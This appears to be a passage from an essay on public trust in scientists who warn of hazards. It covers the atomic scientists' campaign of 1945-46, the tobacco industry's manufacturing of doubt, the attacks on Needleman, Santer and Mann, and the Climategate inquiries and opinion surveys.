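The scientists' larger goal was international control of atomic energy. In March 1946 a government board proposed an international agency that would take over only the dangerous parts of atomic work and leave the rest to nations and private researchers. The scientists liked this plan, which the government published as the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), but most Americans wanted to keep the bomb. Melillo's *How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans* cites an October 1945 poll in which only 17 percent wanted the UN Security Council to control the making of atomic bombs.

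The scientists published *One World or None* (1946), a book about atomic weapons and their danger, which Drueding calls their greatest educational effort. William Higinbotham, who chaired the Federation, asked the advertising industry for help, and from late summer 1946 announcers read the scientists' warnings on popular radio programmes, including Bob Hope's. In one spot, the announcer told listeners that ignorance about the atom was a keg of dynamite and that they were sitting on it.

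Few scientists have ever had more authority with an audience than the atomic scientists had after August 1945. The public first learned of the bomb that month, when the destruction of two cities proved that the physics was right. The scientists also accepted some responsibility. Franck and colleagues had written that scientists could no longer disclaim responsibility for how their discoveries were used, and Oppenheimer said in 1947 that physicists had "known sin". Such admissions may make a warning more believable because they reflect badly on the speaker, a possibility that experimenters have since tested. But when Oppenheimer told Truman in October 1945 that he himself had blood on his hands, the president was disgusted, and months later he was still writing about a "cry-baby scientist".

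Eberhart (1947) analysed surveys from June and August 1946, before and after the navy's atomic tests at Bikini, to learn how the public had responded to the warnings. Ninety-eight percent of Americans had heard of the bomb, but half said they were not at all worried about it and only a quarter admitted they were worried. A third could not say what the United Nations was for, and the rest overwhelmingly opposed letting it control the bomb, mostly because they thought this meant giving the secret to foreigners.

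Only one in seven of the people who weren't worried about the bomb said it was because there was no threat. Most said they couldn't do anything about it, they were too busy, or the government and the scientists should do the worrying. One man, who picked apples for a dollar a bushel, said he had everything he needed and the bomb could come.

The scientists had only partly got their slogan across. Hardly anyone thought that other countries would never be able to make a bomb, yet many who expected a foreign bomb fairly soon still wanted to guard the secret. The claim that there was "no defense" was less successful. A quarter of the public accepted it, while well over a third believed that the United States would find a defence before anyone else had the bomb. Eberhart attributes this to an "immense faith in American science". People reasoned that scientists who could invent the bomb could also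 invent a defence against it. The scientists' success had won them an audience, but it also led that audience to discount what they said about the limits of their abilities.

World control was even harder to argue for, because physicists had no special standing in diplomacy and the scientists disagreed about what they wanted. Some wanted the United Nations to supervise atomic energy. Others, including the chemist Harold Urey, wanted a world government with the power to keep the peace. Melillo thinks such disagreements left the campaign without a clear message. She also blames a lack of money, which prevented the scientists from sending out a pamphlet with the radio spots, and the lack of anything specific for listeners to do. One spot advised them to read the newspapers and form discussion groups.

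### Did the fear misfire?

The historian Paul Boyer argues in *Fallout* (1998) that the campaign backfired. He says the scientists deliberately made people more afraid, expecting them to demand international control, but most Americans decided they would be safer with more and bigger bombs than anyone else. When Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, a few months after the Soviet test, the public overwhelmingly supported him. In Boyer's view, the scientists' warnings had prepared people to do so.

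His strongest evidence comes from Rabinowitch, who had helped run the campaign. In January 1951 Rabinowitch wrote in the *Bulletin* that the scientists had left Americans "half-educated". In his view, people had learned how terrible the bomb was but not that negotiation offered the best way out, and many had ended up in "abject fear or blind hatred". David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had warned in 1947 that fear was "an unreliable ally".

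Some polling fits this account. Time reported a Gallup poll in which 55 percent of Americans thought developing the bomb had been a good idea, down from 69 percent in September 1945. But over a similar period, the share who wanted the country to keep making bombs rose from 61 percent, in May 1946, to 70 percent.

The dates are a problem for Boyer's claim, though. The public had already rejected UN control in October 1945, when the Federation was only just forming, so the campaign did not create that opposition. It is also unclear whether the campaign had terrified anyone by the following August, when half the public reported no worry at all. Boyer could reply that most of the radio spots came later, and that people may not admit fear to an interviewer. If fear made people want more weapons, those who worried should have wanted them more than those who didn't. Eberhart compared the two groups'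 beliefs about foreign bombs and about a possible defence and found only small differences. She did not report whether the groups wanted different policies, which would be a better test of Boyer's claim.

The Cold War is a simpler explanation. Eberhart found that in 1946 most Americans already thought they could not depend on the Soviet Union to be friendly, and that this distrust was often why they wanted to keep the bomb secret. The Soviet test in 1949 and the Korean War in 1950 gave even calm people reasons to want a larger arsenal. Boyer concedes that Soviet policy and anti-Communist hysteria helped to end the scientists' influence, but maintains that the arms race was "rooted in" the terror they had cultivated. That claim goes too far, because Stalin sped up his bomb programme in response to Hiroshima, not American radio broadcasts. International control also needed his consent. The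 UN talks ended in deadlock, and Drueding notes that American support could not change the minds of foreign leaders.

Boyer's own book contains a good counterexample to the idea that fear always backfires. In the 1950s scientists warned that nuclear tests were spreading radioactive strontium, which was turning up in milk and children's teeth. The chemist Linus Pauling and his allies collected the signatures of 11,000 scientists against atmospheric testing. Boyer says that public fear was crucial in bringing about the 1963 treaty that moved American, British and Soviet tests underground. The tests were a visible source of the danger, and asking governments to stop them was a far smaller demand than asking for world government. Boyer's argument still holds in a narrower form. It is easier to frighten people than to control what they do about their fear, especially when the proposed remedy is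 remote and they already distrust the other side.

### Condon, Oppenheimer and official standing

While the UN talks stalled, the campaigners were losing standing with the government. During the fight over the McMahon bill, opponents had portrayed scientists who objected to tighter secrecy as potential spies. In the summer of 1946, a committee linked to the movement dismissed its director, Daniel Melcher. The committee gave other reasons, but Drueding concludes from FBI documents that it wanted to remove any possible Communist influence. From 1947, scientists who had been active in the movement or in left-wing causes found it harder to get the security clearances they needed for their work.

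The best-known case was that of Edward Condon, a physicist prominent in the movement who headed the National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory. In 1946 he had warned, in one of the movement's more frightening articles, that any room or filing cabinet in a city might conceal an atomic bomb. The House Committee on Un-American Activities accused him of associating with spies. Nobody ever proved anything against him, but Drueding writes that the suspicion followed him for the rest of his career.

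Matters got worse in 1950, when Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, confessed to passing the design of the Nagasaki bomb to the Soviet Union. According to von Hippel, nuclear scientists who favoured arms control agreements then came under heavy surveillance, and the Federation declined until its revival in 1970. The movement had by then started to instruct members, in internal memos, to separate their political opinions explicitly from scientific facts, much as Compton had recommended in 1945.

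Oppenheimer fell later and for different reasons. He had kept his distance from the Federation and worked as an insider, for five years as the government's leading technical adviser on nuclear weapons. In 1949 he and other advisers recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb. He also discussed weapons policy in public. In *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, published in the *Bulletin*, Oppenheimer (1953) recalled the hope that the bomb might end great wars. In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance. The following spring a security board examined both his Communist associations before and during the war and his advice on the hydrogen bomb. The board judged him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and in June 1954 the commissioners agreed by four to one.

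The advice that counted against Oppenheimer at the hearing was confidential advice to the government. The hearing is therefore better evidence that an adviser can suffer for giving unwelcome advice, even in private, than that scientists suffer for speaking out, which is how people often cite it. He also lost less than the verdict might suggest. Many leading physicists testified for him, he continued to direct the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton until 1966, and the commission gave him its Fermi Award in 1963. Officials decide who holds a security clearance, so the loss of his does not show whether the public trusted him any less.

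### Influence and credibility

The two campaigns of 1945 and 1946 complicate P1, the premise that scientists' influence depends on their credibility. Largely the same people, with the same prestige, defeated the May-Johnson bill but failed to win international control. Credibility may have been necessary to defeat the bill, since von Hippel reports that congressmen and journalists were eager to meet the young scientists. But Congress could pass a domestic law by itself, while international control also required Stalin's agreement, which trust in American physicists would not have secured.

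Suspicion spread from individuals to a group, as P4 predicts, but more because of espionage and anti-Communism than because of advocacy. Fuchs was a spy, and his confession harmed colleagues who had campaigned openly and passed no secrets to the Soviet Union. The suspicion came mainly from the FBI, congressional committees and security boards. Ordinary Americans had great faith in science in the summer of 1946, after most of a year of campaigning, though without an earlier survey we can't tell whether that faith had grown or shrunk.

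P5 weighs the loss of trust against what advocacy gains. The campaign did achieve something, since civilians took charge of atomic energy, but some scientists lost their careers because of their politics. If Boyer is even partly right, the campaign also did harm that P5 leaves out. Rabinowitch complained that people had believed the warning and drawn the wrong conclusion, not that they had stopped believing scientists. A scientist can do that kind of harm without losing any credibility. To find out whether the campaign also reduced public trust in physicists, pollsters would have had to ask the same questions about them in 1945 and again around 1950, and to ask separately about those who had gone to Washington and those who had stayed in the laboratory.

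## Campaigns to discredit scientists who warned of hazards

Government officials did most of the damage to the atomic scientists' standing, but scientists who found that a product was making people ill were usually opposed by the companies that sold it. Manufactured doubt is an organised effort, usually by an industry with a stake in the matter, to make settled findings look uncertain or their authors look untrustworthy. It complicates P3, the premise that advocacy destroys the appearance of impartiality, because a scientist who advocated and was also attacked may have lost trust for either reason.

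### The tobacco industry's plan

The first solid evidence that smoking harms health appeared in 1950. In December 1953 the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met in New York and asked John W. Hill, who ran the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, for help. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that Hill convinced them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. In January 1954 the companies announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in a newspaper advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". They promised to pay for research into smoking and health, and claimed there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer.

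The companies then used the committee to fund and promote scientists who doubted the link. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke* describes this work as lucrative for anyone willing to cast doubt. Much of the committee's other money went to respectable research on how cancer develops, which carried little risk for the companies because it seldom tested cigarettes. Company lawyers also helped choose projects, which suggests that the program was not a disinterested search for the cause of a disease. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) examined the lawyers' role using internal papers.

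Tobacco companies kept asking for more proof. In a 1972 memo reproduced by SourceWatch, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, told its president that the industry had for nearly twenty years used a single strategy of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" and calling for objective research as the only way to settle the matter. Scientists could not refute a call for more research as they could a flat denial, because anyone who wants a delay can always ask for another study.

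The best-known document is a 1969 proposal from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. Its author wrote that "doubt is our product" because it was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. According to SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, the document was a plan for advertisements to counter the anti-smoking campaign, and its authorship is an educated guess. People often quote it as the industry's master plan instead. Panzer did describe much the same method three years later, while working for a different organisation.

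Outsiders learned all this late. An anonymous source supplied many of the Brown & Williamson papers that *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) introduced to doctors. Far more became public through lawsuits, and the UCSF Industry Documents Library now holds 14 million tobacco documents. A 1998 settlement dissolved the committee's successor and two other industry research bodies. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* notes that a 2006 ruling barred American companies from recreating them.

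In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue that a few people carried these methods from tobacco to acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. They focus on eminent Cold War physicists, among them Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences who later ran a medical research programme for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. Oreskes and Conway think these men were motivated less by money than by fear that environmental regulation would lead to socialism. They present strong evidence that the same people took part in several of these disputes. But asking for more proof is an obvious way to delay regulation, so its use in a new dispute does not show that anyone copied the tobacco companies.

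### Needleman, Santer and Mann

Panzer was describing attacks on findings, which other scientists can check against the data. An attack on a person requires no new data and gives the audience a reason to disbelieve everything that person says. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* quotes Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive, who lists harassment of opponents among the tobacco industry's regular activities.

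Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and psychiatrist, measured the lead in baby teeth from schoolchildren near Boston. In 1979 he and his colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that children with high lead levels scored about four IQ points lower than those with low levels, although none had obvious symptoms of poisoning. He then became an advocate for reducing lead in petrol. In 1990 he agreed to testify for the government in a lawsuit over lead waste in Utah.

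Defence lawyers hired two psychologists, Claire Ernhart and Sandra Scarr, who examined Herbert Needleman's data on lead and children's intelligence. Ernhart had criticised his work for years and had received research money from the lead industry. In 1991 she and Scarr complained to federal officials that he had selected children and variables to produce the result he wanted. His employer, the University of Pittsburgh, investigated, and in 1992 its hearing board found no scientific misconduct, though it criticised his account of his methods. He published a correction in 1994. His finding has held up. Lanphear and colleagues (2005) pooled data on 1,333 children from seven studies and found that IQ fell as lead in the blood rose, even at low levels.

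Needleman's case fits the credibility argument fairly well, since he had advocated before anyone accused him of misconduct, and his accusers saw his data because he had agreed to testify. The argument doesn't fit the case of Ben Santer, a climate scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. For the IPCC's 1995 report, Santer led the writing of the chapter on whether people were changing the climate. The report concluded that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence". After governments met in Madrid to approve the report, Santer revised the chapter in response to comments from them and from reviewers.

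In 1996 the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group of fossil fuel companies and other businesses, accused Ben Santer, an IPCC lead author, of "scientific cleansing". The physicist Frederick Seitz wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that he had never seen a more disturbing corruption of peer review, and suggested abandoning the IPCC process. P4 predicts that distrust of one scientist will spread to an institution, and Seitz was trying to spread it from Santer to the IPCC.

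Nobody held a formal misconduct inquiry into Santer. The IPCC's leaders replied that its procedures had called for the revisions, and about 40 other scientists signed his letter of defence. Paul Edwards and Stephen Schneider later examined the episode and concluded that he had followed the rules, though they found the rules vague about changes made so late. Schneider was a prominent climate scientist who took part in the IPCC, so their review was not independent. Santer had not campaigned for any policy before the accusations. He was close to what Pielke calls a science arbiter, but some powerful companies did not welcome his conclusion.

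Michael Mann's critics first attacked his findings. He was the lead author of two papers, in 1998 and 1999, that used tree rings and other records to reconstruct past temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere. Their graph, known as the hockey stick, was roughly flat for centuries and then rose sharply. From 2003 Stephen McIntyre, who had worked in mining, and Ross McKitrick, an economist, published criticisms of the data and statistics. Mann had little public profile as an advocate in 2003, a year before RealClimate started. In 2006 a National Research Council panel agreed that one statistical step was faulty but judged that it made little difference to the result.

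The attacks that led to Michael Mann's defamation lawsuit came in 2012, when he was well known for publicly defending climate science. Rand Simberg, writing on the website of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compared him to a convicted child molester and said he had "molested and tortured data". The columnist Mark Steyn then called Mann's research "fraudulent" on the website of *National Review*, a conservative magazine. Penn State, Mann's employer, and other investigators had already examined his conduct after stolen emails were published in 2009. The Republic's *Jury awards climate scientist Michael Mann $1 million in defamation lawsuit* reports that they found no misuse of data.

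Mann sued both writers and both organisations in 2012. He won at trial, but Judge Alfred Irving of the D.C. Superior Court later undid much of that victory:

| Date | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 2021 | The court ruled for *National Review* and the Competitive Enterprise Institute before trial. |
| 8 February 2024 | The jury found both writers liable for defamation. It awarded $1 in compensation against each, plus punitive damages of $1,000 against Simberg and $1 million against Steyn. |
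| January 2025 | Irving ordered Mann to pay *National Review* about $531,000 in legal costs. |
| 4 March 2025 | Irving cut the punitive damages against Steyn to $5,000 but left the finding of liability in place. |
| 12 March 2025 | Irving sanctioned Mann for bad-faith conduct at trial. |
| 22 January 2026 | Irving refused to reconsider and set the sanctions at $16,763 for Simberg and $11,405 for Steyn. |

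Irving also ordered Mann to pay Simberg $477,000 in legal fees, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sanctions Award to Defendants in Mann v. Steyn Defamation Case* (2026). *National Review* gave up its award when Mann agreed to drop his appeal against it. In smaller rulings, the judge refused to pause the *National Review* award or to add an unpaid 2020 sanction of $9,589 to the judgment. In *Mann v. Steyn* (2026), a commentary hostile to Mann, Menton took the January 2026 decision to be the last post-trial ruling, which would leave the parties free to appeal.

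The sanctions concerned grants that Mann said he had lost because of the defamation. His lawyers showed the jury a chart that put one loss at $9,713,924, when the correct figure was $112,000. Mann and his lawyers argued that the chart did no harm because the court and the defendants knew he had corrected the number before trial. Irving answered in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Plaintiff's Motion to Reconsider* (2026) that the jury had never heard the correction. His finding is a fair reason to doubt what Mann says about his own losses, but it has no bearing on the temperature record.

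The case is also a rare attempt to prove in court how much an attack on a scientist's reputation had harmed him. The jury found the accusations false and defamatory but awarded Mann only $1 in compensation from each writer. The verdict is therefore weak evidence that such attacks reliably ruin careers, though Mann may have lost more than he proved. Inside Climate News' *Michael Mann’s $1 Million Defamation Verdict Resonates* reports that less prominent researchers still feel under threat over their work.

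### Which accusations lower belief

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) compared attacks on research with attacks on researchers in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*. They ran the same experiment on 439 American college students and then on 199 adults from 39 states. Each person read 24 scientific claims, 12 of which were distractions to hide the purpose of the study. Of the other 12, six appeared alone and six each came with a different kind of criticism. The claims were invented or obscure, so that nobody would already have a firm opinion. One was that a chemical in a foot powder reduced the risk of some cancers.

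People rated their attitude to the truth of each claim on a six-point scale. The researchers compared each rating with the average for the same claim when it appeared alone. The table gives the average change in points, with the effect size *d* in brackets.

| What people read after the claim | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | −0.63 (0.44) | −0.57 (0.39) |
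| The scientist fabricated data in this study | −0.70 (0.51) | −0.67 (0.50) |
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier study | −0.79 (0.58) | −0.93 (0.65) |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | −0.59 (0.41) | −0.83 (0.58) |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | −0.07 (0.05) | −0.07 (0.06) |
| Other researchers thought the scientist sloppy | −0.15 (0.11) | −0.12 (0.08) |

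In both groups, the first four criticisms lowered belief by statistically indistinguishable amounts, and the last two had no detectable effect. An eight-year consulting job with the manufacturer reduced belief in the foot-powder claim about as much as fabricated data did, although Barnes and colleagues had expected direct criticism of the research to do more damage than an attack on the scientist alone.

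Treating a conflict of interest as seriously as fraud is a strange way to weigh evidence, because fabricated data are worthless, whereas a paid consultant may still have run a good study. It also makes conflict of interest a tempting accusation, since conflicts are much easier to find than fraud. Barnes and colleagues cite a finding that 91 percent of anti-vaccine websites allege conflicts of interest in medicine. Their results fit the idea that integrity matters more than competence when a scientist is attacked, although people may simply have dismissed colleagues' complaints of sloppiness as gossip.

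The experiment probably overstates the effect of an accusation in a real dispute. Participants read the accusation as a plain statement, often backed by an official investigation, and never saw a reply or learned who was behind the accusation. People who already have a view on climate change or lead would also have more to weigh an accusation against.

### What the attacks imply about advocacy

The scientists in the experiment recommended no policy, yet a single sentence about their conduct lowered belief in their findings. This weakens a common argument that advocacy damages credibility, which is based on cases of scientists who spoke out and then lost standing. Such a case is evidence against advocacy only if scientists who made equally unwelcome discoveries and kept quiet did better. A discovery that threatens an industry gives the industry a reason to attack the scientist who made it,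 and gives the scientist a reason to call for regulation. Advocacy and damaged reputations would therefore often occur together even if advocacy did no harm.

Santer is the clearest example of a reticent scientist under attack, and he became more outspoken afterwards. But these three scientists are famous because people attacked them, so their cases don't show how often quiet scientists escape attack. Advocacy might attract accusers or make an accusation more believable. A fair test would compare advocates with non-advocates whose findings did about equal harm to someone's interests, and three cases are too few for that.

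Scientists can also be attacked without losing credibility. The United States still removed lead from petrol, and the IPCC stated its conclusion about human influence on the climate more firmly in every later assessment. The attacks may have delayed action or discouraged other scientists from speaking, but P3 describes a different harm.

### Warning audiences in advance

Psychologists have tested whether people who know about these tactics can resist them. They call the method inoculation because people get a warning and a weakened form of a misleading argument before they encounter the real one.

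Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) showed Americans an article about a petition in which 31,000 people with science degrees supposedly rejected human-caused global warming. The article widened the gap in acceptance of climate science between supporters and opponents of free markets. It had much less effect on people who had first read about how tobacco companies used fake experts, even though that explanation never mentioned the petition.

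Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017) tested the same petition on 2,167 people. Telling participants that 97 percent of climate scientists agree on human-caused warming raised their estimates of that agreement by about 20 percentage points, but also showing them the petition eliminated nearly all of that increase. A general warning that some groups use misleading tactics preserved about a third of the increase. A detailed warning that some of the signatures were fake and few signers were climate scientists preserved about two thirds.

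Both studies dealt with false claims about what scientists believe. Neither tested an accusation of fraud against a named scientist, so the idea that a warning would have helped Needleman or Santer is a guess. Warnings may also make people suspicious of everything. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed studies of online games that teach players to spot misinformation and found that the games mostly made players more likely to call any item false, including true ones.

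### Telling manufactured doubt from honest criticism

People can use the tobacco story to discredit any critic. In 2003 the *British Medical Journal* published a study by James Enstrom and Geoffrey Kabat that found no significant link between passive smoking and deaths. Enstrom and Kabat had received tobacco industry money. Barnes and colleagues cite the abuse the article drew from readers, who used words such as "comic" and "crappy". The American Cancer Society made a better objection, which did not depend on who funded the work. It said the study could not separate exposed from unexposed people, since almost everyone breathed other people's smoke in the years when it began.

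The law can also discourage honest critics. The media lawyer Seth Berlin told Courthouse News that the Mann verdict could encourage "silence by lawsuit", because courts are poorly equipped to judge statements that fall between fact and opinion. Even people who think Simberg and Steyn deserved to lose can reasonably share his worry.

A critic's funding is a reason to check their work more carefully, but it doesn't show whether the criticism is sound. A better test is whether critics will name the evidence that would change their minds, and whether they stick to that standard once the evidence arrives. An honest critic may set the standard very high, perhaps because regulating a harmless product would put many people out of work. Someone who is manufacturing doubt has to avoid a fixed standard, because the research would eventually meet it.

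The tobacco industry fails this test because it was still calling for research in 1972, eight years after the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. McIntyre and McKitrick's criticism of the hockey stick passes at least the first half, since they made a specific, checkable claim about a method, and a panel found it partly right. Ernhart and Scarr are harder to classify. They worked for an interested party and their charge of misconduct failed, but Needleman had something to correct. The test therefore works better on particular criticisms than on the people who make them.

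It is equally fair to ask scientists who sound an alarm what would make them withdraw it. But it takes years to see whether someone keeps moving the standard. A smoker who read the "Frank Statement" in January 1954 would have seen only an industry promising to pay for research.

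## The Climategate emails and what they did to public trust

In November 2009 someone published the private emails of a group of climate scientists, and many critics of climate science thought the emails were as damaging as the tobacco industry's leaked papers.

The Climatic Research Unit (CRU), a small group at the University of East Anglia in England, compiles one of the main records of global temperature. An intruder copied files from its backup server and released them on 19 November 2009 through a post on a sceptical blog. The files included more than 1,000 emails written between 1996 and 2009, and the affair became known as Climategate. Governments were due to begin negotiating a climate treaty in Copenhagen on 7 December, and critics cited the emails there. British police concluded in 2012 that the attack had come over the internet from outside the university, but they never identified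 the attacker.

### What "hide the decline" meant

In the most quoted email, from November 1999, Phil Jones, the unit's director when the emails came out, told colleagues he had used "Mike's Nature trick of adding in the real temps" in order "to hide the decline". "Mike" was Michael Mann, who had published the first of his hockey-stick papers in the journal *Nature* the year before. The decline was in tree-ring data, and thermometers showed warming, but some American politicians quoted the email as if the world had been cooling and scientists had covered it up.

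In some places, trees grow wider and denser rings in warm summers. Researchers compare the rings with thermometer readings from the same years, then use older rings to estimate temperatures before thermometers existed. Some sets of rings match the thermometer readings until about 1960, then indicate falling temperatures while the readings rise. Scientists call this divergence, and in 2010 they did not fully understand its cause.

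Jones was preparing a graph of the past 1,000 years for the cover of a World Meteorological Organization report. One of its lines came from tree rings analysed by his colleague Keith Briffa. Jones left out Briffa's values after 1960 and continued the line with thermometer readings, so readers saw a single line that kept rising.

*The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review* (Russell, Boulton and colleagues, 2010) sets out two readings of the email. Jones told the review team that "trick" meant the best way of doing something, and that he was justified in leaving out the later tree-ring values because they were a poor guide to temperature. Stephen McIntyre, the critic of the hockey stick, told the team the trick was just "the deletion of inconvenient data".

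Jones is probably right about the word "trick", which scientists often use for a neat method. His defence of the graph is weaker. Nobody needed tree rings to know that the world had warmed since 1960, but the divergence affects how far anyone should trust the rest of the line. If these trees missed the warmth of the late twentieth century, they might also have missed a warm period in the Middle Ages. Readers who saw the line fall after 1960 would have had reason to ask about this, but the graph omitted the fall without any notice.

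Russell and colleagues reached a similar verdict. They thought scientists could cut a series short or join two kinds of data if they said so, and found the graph misleading because it had no such explanation in the image or the caption. They also found that scientists, including those at CRU, had discussed divergence openly in their papers, and that the IPCC's 2007 report covered it properly. So Jones had left the problem off a graph meant for people who don't read tree-ring papers, but had not hidden it from other experts.

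### What the inquiries cleared and what they criticised

Eight committees in Britain and the United States investigated the affair, and none found fraud or scientific misconduct. The university commissioned two of the inquiries. One examined the unit's science, and the other, led by the former civil servant Sir Muir Russell, examined how the scientists had behaved.

Russell and colleagues concluded that the scientists' "rigour and honesty" were not in doubt. Their best evidence was against the charge that CRU had withheld or manipulated temperature records. They downloaded readings from the original sources, calculated the trend themselves, and found that it hardly depended on which weather stations they chose. They also examined three cases in which critics said the scientists had corrupted peer review, and found no evidence for the charge in any of them.

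They were much harsher about secrecy. In 2007 someone used Britain's freedom of information law to ask which weather stations CRU had used. The university replied that the raw data were available on other websites, but the data were useless without the list of stations. After an appeal, it promised the list, then took about six more months to supply it. In July 2009 critics sent some 60 requests in five days. This was clearly a campaign, because one request still contained the template's placeholder text, "insert 5 or so countries". Russell and colleagues thought CRU had helped bring this on itself by being so unhelpful earlier.

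Some of the emails about these requests are worse than the one about the trick. Jones wrote in 2005 that he would rather delete a data file than send it to McIntyre and his co-author. In May 2008 he asked Mann to delete any emails he had exchanged with Briffa about the IPCC report, and said Briffa would do the same. Russell and colleagues called this "clear incitement" to delete emails, though they found no sign that anyone had destroyed material already requested. They also listed words CRU members used for critics or their work, including "prat", "dishonest" and "crap". They thought years of attacks had united the scientists against criticism and might have blinded some of them to criticism with merit.

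Montford, in *Climategate Inquiries*, a report for a British group that opposes much climate policy, argued that the British panels were hurried and insufficiently independent, partly because the university under suspicion had set up two of them. That is a fair reason to distrust a panel's opinion of someone's honesty, but it casts little doubt on the temperature record, because anyone can download the station data and repeat the calculation. Russell and colleagues also admitted that they had mostly failed in their attempt to examine the full archive from which the hacker had taken the emails.

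### The surveys that found a loss of trust

By chance, researchers at Yale and George Mason universities had asked Americans about global warming in the autumn of 2008. They asked again from 24 December 2009 into the first days of January, about six weeks after the release. The first survey had 2,164 respondents and the second 1,001. Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2012), in *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*, reported large falls on every main question:

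| Share of Americans who | Autumn 2008 | Around New Year 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| think global warming is happening | 71% | 57% |
| think human activity is the main cause | 57% | 47% |
| are somewhat or very worried | 63% | 50% |
| trust scientists as a source on global warming | about 83% | 74% |

These figures don't show that the emails caused the fall, since much else happened in those 14 months. Leiserowitz and colleagues therefore asked directly about the affair. Only 29 percent of respondents had heard of it, and about a quarter had followed it at least a little. Of those who had followed it, 53 percent said it had lowered their trust in climate scientists, 43 percent said it had made no difference, and 5 percent said they trusted them more. This suggests that 12 or 13 percent of all adults lost some trust.

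Among people who had followed the story, 80 percent of conservatives said they had lost trust, compared with 9 percent of liberals. The best single predictor of losing trust was individualism, a worldview whose holders tend to oppose climate policies, especially those that involve government action. Fewer than 300 respondents had followed the story, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a 71-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

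Leiserowitz and colleagues concluded that the affair mainly affected people who were already inclined to doubt global warming. Some of the loss of trust was probably real, because about 83 percent of Americans trusted scientists on the subject in 2008, a figure that must include many conservatives. But people are poor judges of what changed their minds. A conservative who already distrusted climate scientists might well say that the emails had lowered his trust, simply because he disapproved of them.

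Television weather presenters were a better-informed audience, and an important one because 56 percent of Americans trusted them on global warming. *"Climategate" Undermined Belief in Global Warming Among Many American TV Meteorologists* (Maibach, Witte and Wilson, 2011) reports a survey of 571 of them in early 2010, with a response rate of at least 42 percent. Eighty-two percent had heard of the affair. Of those who had followed it, 42 percent said it had made them more certain that global warming was *not* happening, and only 2 percent said it had made them more certain that it was. Politics mattered here too, since the first figure was 57 percent among conservatives and 15 percent among liberals. Presenters with a professional certificate in meteorology reacted much like those without one.

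Presenters who had followed the story also trusted climate scientists less than those who had not, with averages of 2.8 and 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 4. Maibach and colleagues thought it equally possible that distrustful presenters were more likely to follow the story. The presenters' other ratings favour this second explanation, because those who had followed the story also had less trust in the mainstream news media and political leaders, although neither group had written the emails.

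### The studies that found little or no lasting effect

William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith used Google searches to measure how long people stayed interested in the emails. Kelly (2014) reports in *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* that searches for "climategate" halved every six days and fell to a tenth of their peak after 22 days. Interest in the golfer Tiger Woods's affair, which made the news at about the same time, faded at the same rate. Searches for "global warming hoax" were more common in the year before the emails came out than in the year after.

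Anderegg took this as evidence that scientists were wrong to think the affair had permanently damaged public trust, but searches alone can't support that conclusion. Someone who decides that climate scientists are liars has no reason to keep searching for them. *What Google searches can (and can't) reveal about climate skepticism* (Hope, 2014) points out that a person who searches for a hoax may be looking for a rebuttal, and the study included a caveat that its data gave no insight into changes of opinion. The searches do show that most people soon stopped paying attention. A smaller group stayed interested. *Climate Deniers Still Tout Debunked Conspiracy 5 Years On* (2014), published by DeSmog, a website that campaigns against climate denial, describes research in which sceptical blogs' interest in the emails kept growing.

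Polls by Jon Krosnick, a political scientist at Stanford University, are better evidence because he asked about trust itself. In March 2010 he was already arguing that most Americans still trusted the scientists who said the world was warming (Shwartz, 2010, *Majority of Americans continue to believe that global warming is real*). He thought scientists were "overreacting". He was then relying partly on his experience of how slowly opinion moves, since he was still referring to his 2009 survey, according to Big Think's *Stanford researcher data show that Climategate has had limited impact*.

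That June, Krosnick polled 1,000 American adults by telephone. Shwartz (2010), in *Stanford Poll*, reports that 71 percent trusted environmental scientists at least a moderate amount, which Krosnick did not consider a decline. Only 9 percent both knew about the emails and thought they showed that climate scientists should not be trusted. About a third remembered hearing of the affair, and *Trust in Scientists*, from Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group, adds that 71 percent of those people could not recall any details of the emails.

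The two groups of researchers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Leiserowitz and colleagues estimated that 12 or 13 percent of adults had lost some trust by January, which they call a significant effect on public opinion. Krosnick found in June that 9 percent rejected climate scientists because of the emails, and calls the effect small. The questions differ, but both results amount to roughly one adult in ten.

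They do disagree about overall trust. Leiserowitz and colleagues report their own nine-point fall and also cite two polls from 2009, taken two weeks apart, between which trust in what scientists say about the environment fell by 11 points. Neither a recession nor the weather is likely to change opinion that much in two weeks. But different organisations ran the two polls, and differences in how they found respondents could explain some of the gap. If the drop was real, trust had apparently recovered most of the lost ground by June.

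Later figures also point to a short dip. In surveys by Leiserowitz and colleagues, 76 percent of Americans trusted scientists on global warming in May 2011, two points more than just after the emails came out but still below the 2008 level. In the Stanford series, the share with at least moderate trust in what scientists said about the environment was 72 percent in 2006 and 74 percent in 2020. Without earlier figures for the same countries, nobody can say whether the emails contributed to the small trust gap that the 68-country comparison found in 2025.

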